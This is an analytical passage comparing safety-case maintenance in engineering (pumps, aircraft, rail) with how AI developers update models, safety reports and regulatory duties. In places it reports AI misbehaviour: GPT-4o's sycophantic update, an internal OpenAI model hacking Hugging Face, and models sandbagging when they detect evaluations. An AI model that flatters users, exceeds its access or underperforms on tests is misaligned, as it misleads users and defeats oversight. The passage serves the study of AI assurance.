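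Kelly advises engineers to set a guarantee at the limit the rest of the case can accept, rather than at the ideal value. A pump that delivers 150 litres a minute would break the 100-litre contract even though an operator could still stop it in time. The slowest operator takes 12 minutes to do so. At 166 litres a minute, the last 2,000 litres take just over 12 minutes to fill, so the overflow argument could accept any pump up to that speed.

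This would also solve the earlier problem of two teams using the same spare time. If the works had fitted the 150-litre pump and then moved its control room, the 14-minute walk would break the operators' guarantee of 12 minutes. The second team would have to re-assess the overflow argument and find that the tank now overflows.

Kelly's example is a safety case with 14 modules for an aircraft computer that runs two programs. Modifying one program affects one module and leaves the other 13 unchanged, if that module's guarantees still hold. Adding a third program requires one new module and changes to two existing ones, leaving 12 unchanged. These are predictions from a design on paper. The number of modules affected is also a poor measure of effort, because one module might take ten times as long to re-assess as another.

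### The trial on a mission computer

In 2006 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) paid the group to try the method alongside a real project. The group wrote a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft that the MOD was buying from BAE Systems. The project wrote a conventional safety case at the same time, so the trial carried little risk. The group hoped to replace the conventional case with the modular one once the method was mature.

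Fenn and colleagues do not name the aircraft, but it was probably the Hawk Advanced Jet Trainer. Some of the group's document numbers contain "AJT", and Rapita Systems, a software company, describes work on a new mission computer for the Hawk.

The trial showed that engineers could write a modular safety case for this type of computer, but not that updates became cheaper. The team identified the kinds of change it expected, but the procedure for recertifying a system after a change was still under development. Fenn and colleagues call the saving "our assertion" and report no modification that engineers put through both safety cases.

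That was a missed opportunity, because two safety cases for the same computer are an unusually good basis for an experiment. The group could have given the same ten changes to two teams, one working with each case, and compared how many hours each team took and how many affected claims it missed.

Fenn and colleagues do not give the extra initial cost either, though they acknowledge that the method requires more detailed analysis early on. A company also needs trained staff, suitable tools and a customer willing to help predict changes. Fenn and colleagues thought the savings on a small system might not justify the effort. They had worked out the dependencies from an existing design, and believed that starting earlier would have brought greater benefits because engineers could have adjusted the design and the safety case together.

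The contracts were harder to write than Kelly had expected. The tables he had proposed for recording them had no space to explain why one claim supported another. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, replaced the tables with short arguments in the same diagrams as the rest of the case.

A more serious difficulty was checking that the assumptions in two modules were compatible. The check is easy if the assumed temperature is 10 to 20°C in one module and 20 to 30°C in the other. It is much harder when the modules describe different things. The computer's module might refer to operating system modes that do not appear in a program's module, and someone has to work out whether the guarantee holds in every mode that matters. The team left this problem for further work.

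The problem of context was still unsolved in December 2013, when Jane Fenn of BAE Systems called it "the heart of the challenge". In *Transferable Safety* (2013), she explains that designers often leave out information because it seemed too obvious on the original project. Kelly and McDermid had found the same habit in 1999, so the contracts had given engineers a place to record their assumptions without ensuring that they did.

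### Reusing approvals in civil aviation

Civil aviation has two narrower arrangements. Under the FAA's guidance on reusable software components, AC 20-148, a supplier can have the evidence for a component, such as an operating system, accepted during one aircraft project and reuse it in later ones. The industry guidance on integrated modular avionics, DO-297, separates acceptance of the shared computer from acceptance of each program and of the combined system. It also covers later changes and reuse.

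Neither replaces approval of the whole aircraft. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby called them "weak mechanisms" and knew of no stringent regime that endorsed building up assurance from separately assessed parts. Regulators look at the whole system and inside every component because the parts may interact. Rushby's 2008 paper *Certification Opportunities for IMA* still listed "incremental cost for incremental changes" as a hope for the next version of the airborne software standard.

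Reusable approvals also serve a different purpose, because they save work when the same component goes into another aircraft, whereas the group's modules were meant to save work when a component changes in the same aircraft. Fenn asks what evidence would still be valid if a second aircraft used identical software with a different compiler, a faster processor or a different way of scheduling tasks. A faster processor could change the order in which programs finish their work, even though it sounds like an improvement, as the faster pump did.

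Moving evidence between civil and military aircraft is harder still. BAE Systems buys radios and navigation equipment that suppliers developed to civil standards. Civil rules set the required rigour for a whole piece of equipment, while the British military standard can set it for just the functions that reduce a risk. Fenn says the safety work on bought-in systems can outweigh the savings from not developing them.

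### Changes that cross the boundaries

The group published a fuller version of its process in 2012. In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat applied the main steps to a system that estimates the fuel in a Scania truck and warns the driver when it is low. They divided a simplified safety case into five modules and chose one expected change, a display of how far the truck could travel before running out. To make room for it, engineers would merge the low-fuel warning into the program that estimates the fuel level.

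The change affected three of the five modules, including all of the warning module. It presumably also affected a fourth, the estimation module, which would take over the warning, although Jaradat and colleagues do not list it. The engineers had predicted this change, but a module boundary ran between the two programs they planned to merge. Different boundaries might have contained the change, though Jaradat and colleagues thought it better not to constrain a system's designers unnecessarily.

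An unexpected change is likely to fit the boundaries even less well. In *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts*, Jaradat and Bate accept that it is difficult to list all future changes. They suggest measuring how far each component's properties can vary before a safety requirement fails. The 166-litre limit for the pump is a simple example, as it applies whatever the reason for a faster pump, including reasons nobody predicted. The method only covers properties that somebody thought to measure.

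An unrecorded dependency is more dangerous than a badly placed boundary. On the Cambrian lines, the signallers' check depended on the screen staying accurate when an upload failed. Separate routes would have ensured this, but nobody wrote a requirement for them. A contract copied from those requirements would have had the same gap, and engineers could have confirmed after every modification that the contract still held. The trial team identified dependencies by hand and considered this adequate for that computer, but said higher-risk systems would need a more formal method.

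Some hazards also belong to no single module. On the Nimrod, the refuelling valve and the hot-air duct could both work as designed and still start a fire together. Kelly proposes giving interactions their own modules. In a simpler, four-module example from Kelly, a change to memory management could affect the interaction module and, through it, the other three. This approach is sound for interactions that engineers can identify, but it limits the saving because they must review the interaction module again whenever a change alters how the parts work together.

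The Boeing 737 MAX shows both a strength and a limit of the method. A contract between MCAS and the angle-of-attack sensor would have required someone to ask whether a single sensor was reliable enough for what MCAS could now do, which the changed product rule did not require. But the crews also had to deal with a stick shaker and several conflicting warnings at once, and an engineer could assess that only by considering the whole cockpit. Engineers may safely assess a contained change to a pump or a program within its own module, but if a change affects what operators see or how quickly they must act, engineers should assess it in the module for the whole system, even if every contract still holds.

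### Is the method in use?

The standard for the diagrams that many engineers use in safety cases now includes modules and contracts. *Improving European Aviation Safety Approvals* (Bull, 2016) describes a project, funded by the European Commission, that used modular arguments to bring together approvals across aviation. The project aimed partly to catch interactions that existing approval methods can miss.

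Modular software itself still has strong support in defence. In *Software Defined Combat Systems* (2025), Lim and Di Camillo, who work for a company that sells software testing tools, recommend practices for developing it. But a modular program can have an undivided safety case, so interest in modular software is not evidence that companies use modular safety cases.

There appears to be no published account of a military aircraft relying on a modular safety case in 2025 or 2026, or of anyone measuring what such a case saved over several updates. Military safety cases are rarely public, so companies may be using the method privately. Still, its supporters have had nearly 20 years since the trial to publish a measured saving, and would have had good reason to do so if it were large.

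## AI developers: safety cases for systems that are updated often

Companies that build large AI models change them far more often than anyone changes a reactor or an aircraft, and they can seldom confine a change to one part. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways a developer can alter a model after release, such as training it further, storing its weights less precisely, or rewriting its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation). The developer can also give the model new tools or change the filters that block dangerous requests. Any of these changes could make a claim in a safety case false.

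### How often the models change

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record new Claude models on six dates in 2025 and on 13 dates in 2026 up to 9 November. The average gap between launches fell from 55 days to 23. OpenAI released ten numbered versions from GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (the date given by 9to5Mac) to GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026, or about one every 52 days.

Those figures leave out changes to models already in use. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's more recent notes, together list at least 15 such changes from January 2025 to November 2026. OpenAI adjusted its models' tone, rewrote system prompts, changed how long models think before answering, and withdrew two faulty updates.

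On 29 October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on its Free and Go plans, but did not change the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans. Two people who used "GPT-6" that day may have been using different models, so a safety case for GPT-6 would have to specify which model it covered.

Unannounced changes are harder to count. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin and three colleagues, describes a cheap way to look for them. Before a model produces each word, it assigns a probability to every word it might use. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the most likely first words of the reply, with their probabilities. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has been changed, so they used a statistical test to find lasting shifts. They found 37 probable changes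 that the providers had not announced.

This is weak evidence about the leading developers. Of the 37 changes, 34 were to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most happened at companies that host other developers' models. New chips or software can also shift the probabilities, and the test cannot distinguish those shifts from the effects of a change to the model. Most services also hide the probabilities. But the result means a customer who pays for a named version cannot assume it will stay the same.

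### What developers publish

AI developers publish several documents that do part of a safety case's job.

| Document | Content | When the developer writes or revises it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests of a model before release | For a big launch; a smaller update may get only a release note |
| Risk report | An argument about how much danger the company's models pose | Every three to six months, under a plan Anthropic announced in February 2026 |
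| Safety framework | How the company assesses and limits risk in general | At least once a year, under the EU code and Californian law |
| EU model report | Why a model's risks are acceptable | When something undermines the justification, and on a schedule for the most capable models |
| California transparency report | Facts about a model and, from large developers, a summary of their risk assessments | With each new or substantially modified model |
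| Release notes | What has changed | With most announced changes |

Risk reports and EU model reports are the closest to a safety case, because each must include an argument for a conclusion. System cards are mostly evidence. Release notes are the most up to date, but they rarely mention safety.

A developer may also rely on an older document for a new product. In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, and referred readers to o3's system card because the underlying model was the same. Ansaldo argued similarly that its signalling software for Wales was safe because it resembled the French version. OpenAI's argument was stronger because the two models had the same weights. But o3-pro scored higher than o3 on mathematics, science and programming tests, so tests of o3 might have understated what o3-pro could do.

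### Duties to update

The most detailed duties are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code must write a report on each model powerful enough to pose risks to society as a whole, explaining why those risks are acceptable. It must also list conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. The limit of 350 cracked bricks at Hunterston B worked in the same way.

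The code gives other grounds for an update:

- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer, if these materially change what the model can do or tends to do
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better test methods, or other developments that cast doubt on the earlier assessment

An incident can put a report out of date even if the system hasn't changed. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, one of OpenAI's internal research models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, and OpenAI added safeguards to GPT-6 as a result.

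If a developer deliberately makes a material change to a model, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It need not repeat the parts of the earlier assessment that still hold, but it needs some form of impact analysis to identify them. If the update is needed for another reason, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time". Once the developer has approved an update, it must give the EU's AI Office access to it within five business days.

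A developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The six-month rule will rarely matter if models keep being replaced as quickly as in 2026, because a new model needs a report by the time it goes on the market. Each Opus and Fable model that Anthropic replaced that year had been the newest in its line for only six to 12 weeks.

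However, older models stay in service. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about 15 Claude models were still available, not counting its restricted Mythos models. Once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, the scheduled updates stop. The company then has to notice for itself if, for example, someone finds a new way around a year-old model's safeguards.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, according to the National Law Review. They must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, in the words of the California Legislature's analysis. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The framework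 must cover any criteria that would trigger updates and disclosures, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Developers therefore largely decide which modifications are substantial, just as offshore companies decide which changes are material and US nuclear licensees screen their own changes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

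Developers choose some of the triggers for testing their models. Under the EU code, they should run lighter tests between full assessments, at points they choose based, for instance, on time or the computing power used in training. In 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of further training, and Anthropic promised a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements. Both also promised tests after large increases in computing power. In the six months to 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched models on nine dates, so a six-month trigger on its own would now be much too slow.

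### When documents and models disagreed

The best-documented mismatch is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

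Two days later OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Boeing had presented the 737 MAX's changes separately and never assessed their cumulative effect. OpenAI, by contrast, tested the combined model, but none of the tests it used to decide on release measured sycophancy.

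Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were good and users in a small trial liked it. The company later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and to publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case claiming that GPT-4o was free of sycophancy, so this was not strictly a stale safety case. The deployed model no longer met the standard set in the Model Spec, and OpenAI had no test that would have revealed this. The EU code, which came out three months later, might not have prevented the release. It requires developers to assess a material change before releasing it, but OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle.

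Settings can also change by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2. It unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which users choose for harder questions, and took 25 days to restore it. A model that thinks for less time is probably worse at both dangerous and useful tasks, so this error may not have made anyone less safe. An accidental increase would be more worrying, because tests at the old setting would understate what the model could do.

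In 2025, three modified system prompts reached users of Grok, the model that xAI runs on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. If xAI's account is right, its change control failed, because one person could alter a deployed model's instructions without effective checks. Rewriting a prompt takes minutes and needs no training run, so it is probably the easiest change to make outside the proper procedure.

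Developers sometimes publish safety evidence only after a model is in use. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 but published its detailed safety results on 14 May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. The company said GPT-4.1 had gone through its standard safety evaluations, but did not explain the delay. For about a month, businesses built products on the model without being able to see those results.

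OpenAI's monitoring worked better in June 2025, when automated tools detected more flagged content after an update to its o4-mini model. OpenAI withdrew the update less than a week after releasing it. The update was only supposed to improve the length of the model's answers, which shows how hard it is to predict a change's effects from its purpose.

### When reviews take longer than the gap between updates

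If a developer needs six weeks to review a model and update its safety case, and releases an update every two weeks, it will have three reviews in progress at once (the review time divided by the time between updates). The table shows the same calculation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's release rates. The 13-month review time in the table comes from the NRC's review of Waterford 3, the quickest among the four nuclear upgrades.

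| Gap between updates | One-week review | Six-week review | 13-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 3 | 28 |
| 23 days (Anthropic's launches in 2026) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 17 |
| 52 days (OpenAI's numbered versions) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 |

A developer with a single review team could review one version at a time. The team starts on version 1 and finishes six weeks later, when the developer has just released version 4, and then starts on version 4. The published safety case is always at least three updates behind the released system, and is five behind just before the next one is published.

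With three teams, the developer could hold back each update until its review is complete. Users would still get an update every two weeks, but each would arrive six weeks late. Each version under review would also build on the one before it. If one review in ten leads to a change in the model, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the two earlier versions still under review will change, forcing the team reviewing the newest version to repeat some of its work.

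The developer could also screen its updates and fully review only the important ones. If one update in five needed a full review, the reviews would occupy one team for six weeks in every ten. The other 21 or so updates a year would not get a full review. If the screening wrongly passed one in 20 of those, the developer would release about one update a year without properly assessing it, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 could easily have been one of these.

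Delay is probably a bigger obstacle than money. A developer that waits six weeks for a review risks losing customers to a rival that releases without waiting. HSE estimated that adding to an offshore safety case and reviewing all of it cost £30,000. Thirteen such reviews a year would cost £390,000, or about 0.1% of the $500 million in revenue at which California considers a developer large. A large developer could afford this even if reviewing an AI model cost ten times as much.

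Automating tests can shorten the review. If four of the six weeks are spent on tests that a computer could run overnight, the review would take about two weeks and keep up with the updates. The remaining time is spent deciding which claims the results affect and challenging the argument, and this work is harder to speed up.

### Proposals for faster updates

The early paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update safety cases after deployment as a question for further research. Later that year, Carmen Cârlan, who co-wrote the review of 26 maintenance methods, worked with colleagues to propose "dynamic" safety cases as an answer. In these, software monitors the evidence and flags the claims that need attention.

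The idea comes partly from driverless cars. UL 4600, an American safety standard for them, recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. Suppose a claim depends on a car's sensors missing no more than one pedestrian in a million. If road data show a higher rate, the claim is false even if the car has never hit anyone. An indicator like this would have exposed the Nimrod's unrealistic leak rate.

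Cârlan and colleagues link such indicators to claims in a form that a computer can check. When a result crosses its threshold, the software flags the claim and whatever depends on it, and people then revise the argument. They demonstrated the method on a template safety case about whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, which includes a reusable argument for models that keep changing. They also point out that many organisations build products on a model that another company owns and may change without notice. These organisations are in the same position as Network Rail when the French signalling design changed, except that their own systems may change too.

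*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, a 2025 paper on autonomous systems, describes a way to estimate the work an update will require, which many of de la Vara and colleagues' respondents found hard to do. Engineers label each claim in advance with the effort needed to redo its evidence, then use that label when a change reopens the claim. No leading AI developer appears to have published results from using any of these methods over a series of real updates.

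An indicator also covers only what someone has decided to measure, so a dynamic safety case for GPT-4o would have helped in April 2025 only if it had included a sycophancy test. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore calls for reassessment at regular intervals and when new risks appear, as well as after major changes. Nuclear sites already combine updates with periodic reviews.

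The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has worked more on the arguments themselves. Its *Safety cases at AISI* describes plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any yet built, focusing on the risk that people lose control of them. In an earlier paper, the institute set out an argument based on "inability", meaning that a model cannot do some dangerous thing.

Such an argument does not hold for long, because developers keep making their models more capable. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, the developer needs a different argument, for instance that its safeguards stop people from misusing the ability.

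American regulation of medical devices takes another approach, letting makers agree changes in advance. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a device that uses AI can submit a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications still need a new application.

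At the chemical works, a plan might allow any pump that delivers up to 166 litres a minute with the present motor, as long as the works repeats the drill. The 250-litre pump would need a full review. An AI developer's plan might allow monthly adjustments to a model's tone, as long as the developer runs fixed tests, tries each change with a few users and can restore the old version within a day.

A plan like this would work well for routine updates but poorly for a much more capable model, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. It would also carry less weight than a medical plan unless someone outside the company had to approve it. The EU code and SB 53 require developers to publish or submit reports, but don't require them to wait for approval.

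### Where the comparison with industry breaks down

Further training typically adjusts all of a model's weights, so a developer cannot list the parts a change affects the way engineers can list the equipment connected to a pump they are replacing. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of extra training from a model's reply to the letter "x", which was unrelated to the training material. A small shift in probabilities need not affect safety. But a developer cannot tell from the design alone whether changing a model's tone will leave its refusals of dangerous requests intact, so the developer has to test those refusals again.

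The tools, filters and access rules around the model are more like parts of an ordinary machine. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted a web-reading tool in one of its products to addresses that had already appeared in the session, to reduce the risk of data theft. Engineers could trace which safety claims depend on that restriction. A modular safety case might therefore work for these parts, with the model as one large module that engineers reopen whenever they retrain it.

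AI developers have an advantage in retesting. Nuclear engineers can't subject a reactor to an earthquake after each modification, so they have to work out which evidence still holds. An AI developer can run thousands of test questions on every new version and keep an exact copy of the old one in case the update has to be reversed. For many claims, repeating all the tests may be cheaper and safer than deciding which ones to skip.

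But a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being tested. The EU code's definition of deception covers cases where a model detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The tests may also change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that AI tools may select, summarise or produce the evidence in a safety case. If a developer updates the model that grades its tests, the new scores may no longer be comparable with the old ones.

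A bad update can also spread much faster than a bad modification to a plant, such as a badly chosen pump, which affects one site. The GPT-4o update reached ChatGPT's users in about a day. Releasing an update to a small share of users first limits the harm, if the developer measures the right things during the trial.

AI models are also in service for much less time. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after launching it, so no single model is likely to drift from its documents for decades, as Millstone did. The greater danger is that developers copy an assumption from one model's report into the next without checking it, as Boeing did when it adapted the 737 NG's documents for the MAX. The EU code's yearly assessment covers a company's general methods. It would also be useful for people who did not write the model reports to check each year the assumptions that successive reports share.
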